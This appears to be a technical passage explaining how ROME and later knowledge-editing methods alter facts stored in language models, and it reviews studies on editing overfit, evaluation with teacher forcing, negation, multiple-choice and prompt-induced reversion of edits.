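$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_z(\text{English} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

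Here $p$ is the prompt about her mother tongue, the $x_j$ are random texts placed in front of it, and $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place. The first term falls as "English" becomes more probable. The second term measures how much the model's predictions have changed on one other prompt, $p'$, "Danielle Darrieux is a". It penalises values of $z$ that make the model describe her as something other than an actress.

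Finally, ROME changes $W$ so that her key returns the new value. Let $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values already in the store. ROME looks for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that makes $\|\hat{W}K - V\|$ as small as possible while meeting the condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly. If $W$ was the best fit to the old pairs, then $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. The extra condition adds a term to this equation,

$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top},$$

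where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C = KK^{\top}$ gives

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ determines $\Lambda$. Nobody can list all the keys in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$, the covariance of the keys, from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles.

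### Why the change spreads

The formula also gives the effect of the edit on any other key $k$:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Every output moves along the same line, and only the amount $s(k)$ varies with the key $k$. This is what "rank one" means in the method's full name, Rank-One Model Editing. For Darrieux's key, $s$ is 1.

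A case with two dimensions shows the consequences. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that before the edit every key returns itself. Darrieux's key is $(1, 0)$ and the desired value is $(0, 1)$. Then

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Key | Output before | Output after | $s(k)$ |
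|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, the edited subject | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(0, 1)$, an unrelated key | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 0 |
| $(0.8, 0.6)$, a similar key | $(0.8, 0.6)$ | $(0, 1.4)$ | 0.8 |

The edit does not change the output for the unrelated key, but the output for the similar key now points entirely in the direction of the new answer. Any matrix that gives the first two outputs must also give the third, whatever formula produced it, because the similar key is 0.8 times the first key plus 0.6 times the second. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to keep them apart, and $C$ steers the change away from directions that many stored keys share. But keys very close to $k_*$ still receive most of the change.

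Some of that spread is useful, since an edit survives rewording only because the reworded prompt produces a similar key. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between a subject's keys in the original and reworded prompts in GPT-J. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The similarity averaged about 0.80 at layer 5, the same as for the similar key in the example, and about 0.50 at layer 25.

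Prompts about Darrieux's other properties also produce a similar key. A language model processes text from left to right, so in "Danielle Darrieux was born in the year" it reaches her name before the words that show what the prompt is about. The block therefore returns nearly the same new value whether the prompt is about her language or her birth. (A "not" after her name also comes too late to affect this value, which is why negation makes a good test of edits.) The later layers have to use "English" when the prompt is about her language and ignore it otherwise, but the search for $v_*$ included only one prompt on another topic, "Danielle Darrieux is a".

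Meng and colleagues noticed a mild form of this problem and called it *essence drift*. After ROME changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

Later methods change parts of this procedure. MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers. It fits the new values by least squares, whereas ROME matches its one value exactly (*A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, 2024). AlphaEdit, from Fang and colleagues, restricts the weight change to directions that a sample of stored keys does not use, so the outputs for those keys stay the same. Neither method gives the model a separate key for each question about Darrieux.

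### Editing overfit

In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) measured how often edited models give the new answer to the wrong questions. They define *editing overfit* as an edited model's increased tendency to give the new answer, called the edit target, to questions that involve the edited subject or relation, even when the correct answer is unrelated to the target.

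Three of their measures are average probabilities. They record how probable the edited model makes the edit target, the correct answer and the answer that was correct before the edit. Two more compare these probabilities question by question. The *Editing Overfit Score* is the share of questions for which

$$P(\text{correct answer}) > P(\text{edit target}),$$

so a high score is good, despite the name. The *Answer Modify Score* is the share for which the correct answer is more probable than the old one.

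The EVOKE benchmark contains 1,489 false edits and four tests in which the edit target is always the wrong answer. One edit changes the birthplace of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The table gives the results for GPT-J before and after ROME edits.

| Test and example | Correct answer | Probability of the edit target, before → after | Correct answer more probable than the target, before → after |
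|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-hop*: What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from? | Cheesesteaks | 0.3% → 41.0% | 94.2% → 34.9% |
| *Same subject*: The profession of Spike Hughes is | Musician | 0.6% → 54.2% | 80.4% → 6.8% |
| *Same relation*: Max Mosley originates from | London | 0.3% → 2.5% | 84.3% → 79.6% |
| *Distracting prefix*: Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | London | 4.6% → 26.1% | 64.8% → 32.6% |

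On multi-hop questions, GPT-J gave the edit target an average probability of 41%, more than twice the 18% it gave the correct answer. With MEMIT, the target's average probability was 25.8%. This helps explain why so many of the wrong answers on MQuAKE were neither the new answer nor the old one.

The multi-hop result alone doesn't show that the model has tied the target to the subject's name. In these questions the edited fact is always the first step, so the edit target is also the bridge entity. A model that answers "Philadelphia" may have correctly followed the chain to the city and then stopped, perhaps because it worked out the city too late in its layers to look up the food.

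The same-subject test rules out this explanation, because Philadelphia is not an intermediate step in working out Hughes's profession. The target's probability was even higher in this test, and the correct answer was more probable than the target in only 6.8% of cases. Questions about other people's origins were barely affected. We would expect this pattern from a method that stores the new value under the subject's name.

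After ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact, GPT-J gave the target a probability of 56.5% on questions about the same relation, so a model trained to say that Hughes came from Philadelphia would often say the same of other people. With MEND, the probability was 13.3%. According to Zhang, Ye and colleagues, these results differ from those of ROME and MEMIT because fine-tuning and MEND link the target to the whole prompt, while ROME and MEMIT mainly change how the model represents the subject.

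The distracting prefix is a less specific test because it states the new fact just before the question, so the model may copy the target from the prefix. Copying is probably why even the unedited GPT-J gave the target 4.6%.

### Training the model to use the fact

Ordinary remedies for overfitting helped only partly. Limiting how far fine-tuning could move any weight reduced the new answer's average probability on multi-hop questions from 42.5% to 3.3%. But it also reduced the share of reworded prompts on which the new answer was more probable than the old one, from 98% to 45%. Making many edits at once changed little.

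When Zhang, Ye and colleagues added reworded versions of the new fact to MEMIT's training examples, overfitting got worse. When they added other facts about the same subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, overfitting fell in all four tests. These facts resembled the questions in the same-subject test, so practice on that kind of question may explain part of the improvement there. The model also improved on the multi-hop questions, which were less similar to the added facts.

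Their own remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), starts from the observation that models use a new fact more sensibly when they read it in the prompt. It runs the unedited model with a sentence such as "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" before the edit prompt, and uses the result as a pattern for the edited model, which does not see that sentence. The search for the new value then minimises

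$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{subject}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}.$$

The first term keeps a later layer's hidden state at the subject's name close to its value in the unedited model. The second does the same for the next-word predictions. The third raises the probability of the edit target, as in ROME. The weights $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the balance between the three terms.

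| GPT-J | Unedited | ROME | ROME with LTI | MEMIT | MEMIT with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop: edit target | 0.3% | 41.0% | 11.1% | 25.8% | 16.4% |
| Multi-hop: correct answer | 5.2% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 18.5% | 17.0% |
| Multi-hop: old answer | 12.6% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Same subject: edit target | 0.6% | 54.2% | 10.2% | 33.5% | 20.0% |
| Same subject: correct answer | 7.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
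| Reworded edit prompt: new answer beats old | 15.5% | 99.3% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 91.0% |

(All rows except the last are average probabilities.)

LTI clearly reduces overfitting but does slightly worse on reworded prompts. Zhang, Ye and colleagues also conclude that overfitting suppresses correct answers on complex tasks, and that reducing it can improve performance. Their same-subject results support this, but their multi-hop results don't. LTI made the correct answer to multi-hop questions slightly less probable in every comparison, on GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. With ROME on GPT-J, LTI lowered the target's probability by 30 points and raised the old answer's by about 3, but didn't raise the correct answer's, so most of the probability went to other outputs.

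An average probability can hide some improvement. The correct answer may become the most probable one only because the target's probability falls, without becoming more probable itself. This may have happened in one of their examples, an edit that moves the Lebanese town of Bhamdoun to Portugal. Asked for the capital of the country where Bhamdoun is located, GPT-J answered "Portugal" after a ROME edit and "Lisbon" when the edit used LTI. But one example doesn't show how often this happens.

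### Writing the same fact into several layers

The January 2026 study by He and colleagues tests more directly whether the edit target interferes. They edited one fact at a time in GPT-J with ROME and asked two-hop questions from MQuAKE, using a prompt that encouraged an immediate answer. The edited fact was the first step in 240 questions and the second in 359.

For the first group, they counted the questions that the model answered correctly, $n_{\text{before}}$. They then removed the first-step answer from the model's possible outputs and counted again, $n_{\text{after}}$. Their overfitting rate is

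$$\frac{n_{\text{after}} - n_{\text{before}}}{n_{\text{after}}},$$

the share of otherwise correct answers that the first-step answer had kept out of first place. Without an edit, this happened in 4 of 125 cases, or 3.2%. GPT-J therefore rarely stops halfway through a chain of facts that it learned in training. After a ROME edit in layer 5, it happened in 36 of 121 cases, or 29.8%.

This is a better baseline than the 0.3% in EVOKE. An unedited model hasn't been trained to answer that Spike Hughes came from Philadelphia, so its low score there doesn't show how often it gives a bridge entity from a fact it has learned.

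He and colleagues also wrote copies of the same fact into several layers, which they call *redundant editing*. They reasoned that the first fact of a chain has to be available in an earlier layer than the second, and that someone editing a fact can't know which position it will occupy in a future question. The table shows some of their results. The last column comes from 100 separate CounterFact edits.

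| Edited layers | Two-hop accuracy, first fact edited | Two-hop accuracy, second fact edited | Overfitting rate, first fact edited | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 29.8% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 38.9% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 27.4% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4% | 16.2% | 37.7% | 38.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 55.8% | 17.0% |

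The six-layer edit had the highest overfitting rate, at 55.8% (29 of 52 questions). Some other rows had more affected questions, including 36 after the edit in layer 5 alone. The rate is highest for six layers because the model got so few questions right even with the first-step answer removed. The accuracy of 23.3% means about 56 correct answers out of 240, but the overfitting analysis counts only 23, and this mismatch is unexplained. The rise from 3.2% to around 30% or more appears in most rows and is more reliable than the exact maximum.

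Editing six layers raised the average of the two accuracies from 16.1% to 31.6%, which He and colleagues present as a gain in multi-hop reasoning. All the gain came from questions where the second fact was edited. When the first fact was edited, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

Overfitting could produce this result. When an edit changes the second fact of a chain, the edit target is the correct final answer. Suppose the edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and the question asks which country the tallest building in the world is in. A model that answers "Spain" to almost any question about buildings and countries will be marked correct. Six-layer edits do spread this widely. Their specificity was 17.0%, meaning that the target beat the correct answer in 83% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. The model's accuracy on the unedited first step also fell from 74.9% to 50.1%, so better chaining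 is unlikely to explain the higher score. To check, a researcher could ask similar questions whose chains don't pass through the edited fact, such as which country the tallest building in Asia's largest city is in, and subtract the rate of "Spain" answers from the score.

The six-layer edits also damaged the model's writing. Its fluency score, which falls as text becomes more repetitive, dropped from 620.9 to 289.8. Standard tests of the edits would not have shown these problems, because efficacy was 100% and success on reworded prompts was 99.5%.

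### A new shortcut or too strong an update

These errors may occur because the edit creates a new shortcut from the subject to the answer. The rule "say English whenever Darrieux comes up" fits the edit prompt and all its rewordings as well as "her mother tongue is English" does, much as position and shape both fitted the pictures of stars and moons. The two rules also give the same results on specificity tests about other people, and differ only on the prompt "Danielle Darrieux is a". Liu and colleagues favour this explanation. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a small, meaningless change to an input to force a chosen output, and argue that the problem lies in the aim of editing and can't be fixed by restraining the update.

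The other explanation, favoured by He et al., is that the edit stores the right fact but makes it so strong that it outweighs everything else the model has retrieved about the subject. They found that the old answer was still among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases after an edit, and infer that ROME adds a stronger competing signal without erasing the old one. In support, they cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which found that the place where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict where an edit will succeed. The 46% figure is weak evidence by itself, because French, for example, would probably be among the ten most likely mother tongues for almost anyone, including people about whom the model has stored no facts. The figure needs to be compared with the rate for another plausible answer that was never correct.

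The confidence of edited models is better evidence that the update is too strong. On the 1,000 known facts that Meng and colleagues used for causal tracing, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 27.0%. After ROME edits on CounterFact, the new answer's probability on the edit prompt exceeded the old answer's by an average of 97.9 percentage points, so the new answer must have averaged at least 97.9%. The prompts differ, but the gap is very large. ROME makes the model far more confident in an edited fact, such as English being Darrieux's mother tongue, than it normally is in facts it learned in training.

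Experiments that changed the size of the update also suggest that larger updates cause more overfitting. When He and colleagues wrote a full copy of the fact into each extra layer, overfitting was worst with six copies. Zhang, Ye and colleagues spread a single MEMIT edit over more layers while lowering the limit on its size, and overfitting fell.

Strength doesn't explain all the results. Adding other facts about the subject reduced overfitting, and adding rewordings of the new fact increased it, as the shortcut explanation predicts. The two explanations are compatible, and together they fit the results better than either does alone. The objective allows the model to learn a link from the subject's name to the answer, and the search then strengthens that link until it outweighs the model's other knowledge of the subject.

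Scaling the edit would help to separate them. A researcher could compute the ROME update as usual but apply only a fraction $\alpha$ of it:

$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha\,(\hat{W} - W), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In the two-dimensional example, $\alpha = 0.5$ sends Darrieux's key to $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway between the old value and the new one. If the update is merely too strong, there should be some $\alpha$ at which the model outputs "English" for her mother tongue but gives the same profession and birthplace as before the edit. If the edit has created a shortcut, "English" should become less likely in all these answers at about the same rate as $\alpha$ decreases. Fine-tuning under different limits comes close to this test, and there successful edits and overfitting rose together. But each limit requires a new fine-tuning run, which may find a different solution, and fine-tuning doesn't tie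 the target to the subject the way ROME does.

The size of the update may also explain why LTI works. Its second term keeps the model from giving the target a much higher probability than a model with the fact in its prompt would, so it may produce a smaller update. Without that term, LTI did little better than ROME. Comparing LTI with a ROME update scaled down to the same size would show whether the update's direction also matters.

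A third test would check whether the stored value encodes the relation. A researcher could use ROME to make two edits, each to a fresh copy of a model, one storing that Spike Hughes was born in Philadelphia and the other that he worked there. The researcher would then swap the two value vectors. If each edit still worked with the other's vector, the vectors would contain "Philadelphia" but little about Hughes's relation to the city.

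## Negation, true-or-false and multiple-choice tests of edited models

A model that has only linked the new answer to the subject's name can pass the standard tests of an edit. A model that would not produce the full answer on its own can also pass under some common scoring methods. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore changed the scoring, the question, or both.

### Teacher forcing

Many editing studies use *teacher forcing*, which means scoring a model while feeding it the correct earlier words of the answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes how the evaluator adds the correct answer to the question, runs the model once and reads off its prediction at each position. In ordinary use, the model continues from the words it has already produced. The table shows an invented case in which an edit is meant to teach a model that Wilhelm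 Conrad Röntgen got the first Nobel Prize in physics, treating each word as one token.

| Word | Model sees, with teacher forcing | Prediction | Model sees, in use | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | William | Question | William |
| 2 | Question + "Wilhelm" | Conrad | Question + "William" | Henry |
| 3 | Question + "Wilhelm Conrad" | Röntgen | Question + "William Henry" | Bragg |

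With teacher forcing, two of the three words match, so the usual score is 67%. In use, the model's answer is William Henry Bragg, who shared the prize in 1915.

If $q$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer and $a$ the model's own answer, the two predictions for word $i$ are

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_w P(w \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}), \qquad a_i = \arg\max_w P(w \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

If every $\hat{y}_i$ is correct, the two procedures agree at every step, so the model would also have produced the answer without teacher forcing. Teacher forcing therefore inflates a score only when the scorer gives credit for partly correct answers. It also ends the test after the last word of the correct answer, so the test doesn't show what the model would have written next.

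### Realistic scoring

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such habits matter. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three public question sets. They took questions that a model had got wrong, edited the right answers into it one at a time, and asked the questions again under more realistic conditions. An instruction came before the question, the model wrote until it stopped by itself, and GPT-4o-mini graded the result. With the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, six editing methods averaged 38.5% under these conditions, compared with 96.8% on the same questions under the usual scoring.

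The researchers also changed the scoring rules separately, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Each row of the table keeps the changes above it and adds one more. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE stores its edits outside the original weights.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
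| Instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Grading by GPT-4o-mini, not word matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 8 points, and letting the model decide when to stop lowered it by another 23. The last step also caused the largest drop for FT-M, MEMIT and WISE, although the size of each drop depends partly on the order of the steps. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Some repeated the answer, and others added something irrelevant or false.

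The grader's instructions count a repeated answer as wrong, so "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" fails even though the model has clearly stored the name. The 38.5% therefore measures how often an edited model gives a clean, correct answer, and it probably understates how often the edit installed the fact. An unedited model might also repeat answers, so its score under the same rules, on questions it can already answer, would be a useful baseline.

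Making 1,000 edits in a row caused a much larger failure, which the scoring method can't explain. Models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND gave the new answer to at most 0.2% of the edited questions under realistic scoring and at most 12% under the usual scoring. FT-M did better, with 23% to 53% depending on the model, but the models it edited kept at most 20% of their answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but installed about 2% of the new ones.

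Yang, Sun and colleagues report an average of 9.3% across all methods except FT-M, but their table shows that this figure includes FT-M. Without it, the average is about 2.8%. Applying all 1,000 edits in one batch helped MEMIT, though no method reached 30% in the batch tests. They did not test AlphaEdit, which handled 2,000 edits well in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

Free generation also has scoring problems. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) scored the same edited models in three ways. The table gives accuracy for GPT-J on CounterFact, with 16 edits at a time.

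| Method | Word by word, with teacher forcing | New answer more probable than old | New answer appears in the generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 61.4% | 20.0% |
| MEMIT | 31.2% | 86.6% | 46.2% |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | 35.6% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| New facts in the prompt | 39.1% | 79.4% | 51.1% |

MEMIT ranks first when the scorer compares two probabilities, as CounterFact does, but not under either of the other two scoring methods. Searching the generated text for the answer can also produce accidental matches. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", where the expected answer was Rome, the model wrote about his career in parliament and then mentioned that he was born in Rome, which counted as a success. This method rewards a model for continuing to write, whereas the grader for QAEdit penalises it.

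### Adding "not"

Liu and colleagues used simple prompts and tested every combination of a positive or negated edit with a positive or negated query. For Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the edit could be "is English" or "is not English", and the query could end in "is" or "is not". They edited Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) with nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For each of four datasets, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

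The table shows how often Llama 3 answered with exactly the edit target, as a range over the nine methods. (Wiki-Counterfact is another set of false edits.)

| Edit, then query | Should the model say "English"? | CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English", then "is" | Yes | 96–98% | 94–96% | 78–97% | 65–78% |
| "is English", then "is not" | No | 67–77% | 83–89% | 52–65% | 4–8% |
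| "is not English", then "is not" | Yes | 96–98% | 94–96% | 77–96% | 59–74% |
| "is not English", then "is" | No | 76–86% | 82–92% | 67–82% | 34–56% |

The last row is perhaps the strangest, because the unedited model already names French as Darrieux's mother tongue, so an edit stating that it is not English should change nothing. On CounterFact, however, such edits made the model answer the positive query with the target (here, English) at least three-quarters of the time.

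Liu and colleagues blame the objective of these methods, which trains the model to link "Darrieux" with "English" whatever words come between them, but not to recognise when "English" is the wrong answer. They conclude that precise editing conflicts with learning the full meaning of a fact.

The results fit this account, but the conclusion goes too far. An objective could include negated prompts and penalise the model for producing the target after them. Adding other facts about the subject already reduced overfitting in Zhang, Ye and colleagues' experiments. The same group's LTI method, which also restrains the update, had the lowest error of the nine methods on CounterFact's negated queries, but at 66.9% this kind of restraint is still far from solving the problem.

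The Wiki-Counterfact results contradict the paper's further claim that all nine methods collapsed on all four datasets. On that dataset, a model with a positive edit gave the target for only 4% to 8% of negated queries. The target was still more probable than the old answer in 76% to 81% of cases, but the model usually gave an answer other than the target. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 likewise gave the target for far more negated queries on CounterFact (72.2%) than on Wiki-Counterfact (14.8%).

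### Do unedited models understand the same negations?

Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited models answered the negated queries, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from editing. Suppose the unedited Llama 3 says "French" after both "is" and "is not". An edit that replaces French with English in both places would then have worked as well as the model allows. The extra harm from editing is the difference

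$$P_{\text{edited}}(\text{new answer} \mid \text{"is not"}) - P_{\text{unedited}}(\text{old answer} \mid \text{"is not"}),$$

measured on facts that the unedited model knows. If the edited model says "English" in 73% of cases and the unedited one says "French" in 60%, editing would account for only 13 points.

"The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" naturally ends with "English", because writers often say that someone's first language is not English, and in her case it would be true. The unedited model might therefore complete some negated queries with the edit target, and the researchers would need to subtract those cases as a second baseline.

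Other evidence suggests that weak handling of negation is only part of the explanation. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, adding an irrelevant "not" lowered even GPT-4's accuracy on entailment by about 31 points. But Llama 3's low error on Wiki-Counterfact shows that it doesn't always ignore "not". It would be worth finding out how the Wiki-Counterfact prompts differ from those in CounterFact.

### True or false

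The second test is a true-or-false question without negation. The researchers join the query and the edit target into a statement, tell the model to act as a strict fact-checker and ask whether the statement is true. After a successful edit, the model should accept "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English."

| Dataset | Llama 3 gives the new answer | Llama 3 calls it true | Qwen2.5 gives the new answer | Qwen2.5 calls it true |
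|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98% | 46–77% | 65–94% | 27–37% |
| zsRE | 94–96% | 60–71% | 63–97% | 46–55% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 16–34% | 14–72% | 12–74% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 46–66% | 6–62% | 13–19% |

The edited models often reject a statement that they would produce themselves if given its beginning. This is good evidence that they cannot use the new fact for every purpose, but the test has three weaknesses.

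One is the way the researchers select cases. They exclude a statement if the model called it true both before and after the edit, but apparently keep it if the model switched from true to false. Suppose a model first rejects 80 statements out of 100 and accepts 20. After the edits, it accepts 60 of the 80 and still accepts 10 of the 20. The rule drops those 10 and gives

$$\frac{60}{100 - 10} \approx 67\%,$$

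although the model now accepts 70 of the 100 statements, and 75% of those it used to reject.

Another weakness is that the correct answer is always "true", so a damaged model that called everything true would score 100%. This may explain why EMMET scored 74.1% on MQuAKE with Qwen2.5, while the other eight methods scored between 12% and 17%. After EMMET's edits, the model gave the new answer to only 38.2% of ordinary queries. Also asking about the old answer, which the model should now reject, would show whether it calls everything true.

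The third concerns false edits. Everything else the model has stored about Darrieux still describes a French actress, so a fact-checker that uses this evidence has good reason to reject the edited statement. If it does, the edit can fairly be criticised for leaving the related facts unchanged, but the rejection doesn't show that the model failed to store the new fact.

AlphaEdit had the highest score for Llama 3 on three of the four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 65.4% of the queries and accepted 65.8% of the edited statements, so its score did not drop from the queries to the statements.

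### Old and new answers side by side

Gu and colleagues tested edited models with multiple-choice questions that offer both the old answer and the new one. For example, the unedited Llama 3 answered "Aubert" when asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit replaces this with the correct answer, John Russell Hind. In one version of the test, the model has to pick one of the two names, and in the other it can also answer that it is uncertain. An edited model shows *surface compliance* if it gives the new answer to an open question but does not choose it in the multiple-choice test.

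Researchers edited 1,000 facts from zsRE into Llama 3 with AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, a newer method that needs no training of its own.

| Llama 3 | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the new answer, with teacher forcing | 45.7% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Writes the new answer, without it | 18.1% | 78.0% | 72.5% | 58.5% |
| Chooses the new answer | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |
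| Chooses it after reading a passage for the old answer | 14.0% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| Chooses it after reading a passage for the new answer | 88.5% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 88.9% |

After the RLEdit edits, the model wrote the new answer to 72.5% of questions but chose it for 41.9%. If both figures cover the same questions, surface compliance must affect at least

$$72.5\% - 41.9\% = 30.6\%$$

of them. For UltraEdit the minimum is 21.2%. For AlphaEdit it is zero, because the model chose the new answer slightly more often than it wrote it.

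Relative to the unedited model's scores on each test, AlphaEdit achieved 73% of the possible improvement in writing the new answer and 69% in choosing it. RLEdit achieved 66% and 12%, and UltraEdit 49% and 5%. The paper's title, *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, therefore describes the results for RLEdit and UltraEdit but not for AlphaEdit.

The paper doesn't specify which version of the test produced the scores of 33.7%, 79.4%, 41.9% and 37.3%. They probably come from the version without an "uncertain" option, because RLEdit and UltraEdit score slightly above the unedited model in the table. With that option, models edited by these two methods chose the new answer less often than the unedited model did, and chose "uncertain" much more often. AlphaEdit comes first in both versions.

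To check for biases in the multiple-choice format, Gu and colleagues varied the wording and order of the options. Order made little difference. On average, the unedited model chose the new answer 38% to 41% of the time when given two options, and 50% to 51% of the time when "uncertain" was added. This is odd, because an extra option should draw choices away from the other two. The format alone can evidently shift the result by about 10 points, which is more than RLEdit's gain of 8 and UltraEdit's gain of 4. AlphaEdit's gain of 46 points is far too large for the format to explain.

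Unrelated text also affected the choice. After a passage about, for example, a Scottish country house, the unedited model chose the new answer 17.6% of the time instead of 33.7%. Small differences in this test are therefore weak evidence of what an edit has done to a model's stored facts.

Despite AlphaEdit's good result, the model's scores on general language tests fell steadily as edits accumulated, and its answers about unrelated facts shifted more than with the other two methods. AlphaEdit also raised the new answer's probability relative to the old one the most. A very strong link between subject and answer would help the model choose the new name over the old one, but it would hurt in the negation test, where AlphaEdit-edited Llama 3 answered 73.1% of CounterFact's negated queries with the target. Choosing correctly between two names therefore can't show that the model has learned how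 the name relates to the subject.

### Editing the same fact again

Facts can change more than once, so Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts three times. The first round installed the correct answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third restored the correct ones. For 14 Irene, the answer went from Hind to Karl Ludwig Harding and back to Hind. The table shows how often the model chose the answer from the latest round.

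| Method | Round 1 (correct) | Round 2 (false) | Round 3 (correct again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

No method returned to its first-round score. After the third RLEdit round, the model chose the correct answer less often than before any editing (33.7%). The researchers attribute this to residues that conflicting edits leave behind.

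The second round is hard to compare with the others because false answers start at a disadvantage. The unedited model already chose the correct answer a third of the time, perhaps because some of these facts were in its training data, which would not have similarly favoured a false answer such as Harding. Rounds 1 and 3 can be compared more fairly. Between them, UltraEdit lost 3 points, which could be noise, while AlphaEdit lost 23 points, which is too large a drop to be noise.

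That loss could come from conflict between edits or from the cumulative damage of many edits. The model had received 3,000 edits by the end of round 3, and Yang, Sun and colleagues found that far fewer can damage a model. To separate the two causes, researchers could replace round 2 with 1,000 edits to unrelated facts. If round 3 still fell short by 23 points, conflict would not be the cause.

### Prompts that bring the old fact back

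In the multiple-choice test, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer in only 5.9% of cases after reading a passage that supported the old one, less often than the unedited model. Following the passage was not in itself a mistake, since the prompt included an instruction to use the given information. But the edit evidently did nothing to make the model keep to the new fact when a passage contradicted it.

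Xie and colleagues call this kind of reversal *superficial editing*. If $f'$ is the edited model, $x$ the question, $a$ a text placed in front of it, $o$ the old answer and $o^*$ the new one, an edit is superficial when

$$f'(x) = o^* \quad\text{but}\quad f'(a + x) = o.$$

The tests used three kinds of text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing the old fact. The table shows how often Llama 3 returned to the old answer.

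| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

The researchers selected cases in which such a text had already brought back the old answer after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND. This should favour AlphaEdit in the comparison, but AlphaEdit still did worst with the first two kinds of text, so its weakness there is probably real.

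Xie and colleagues looked inside the model and found that, at the end of the subject's name, the added text weakened the new answer in the early layers without strengthening the old one. This may be because text in front of the name changes the subject's key, so the edit applies less fully.

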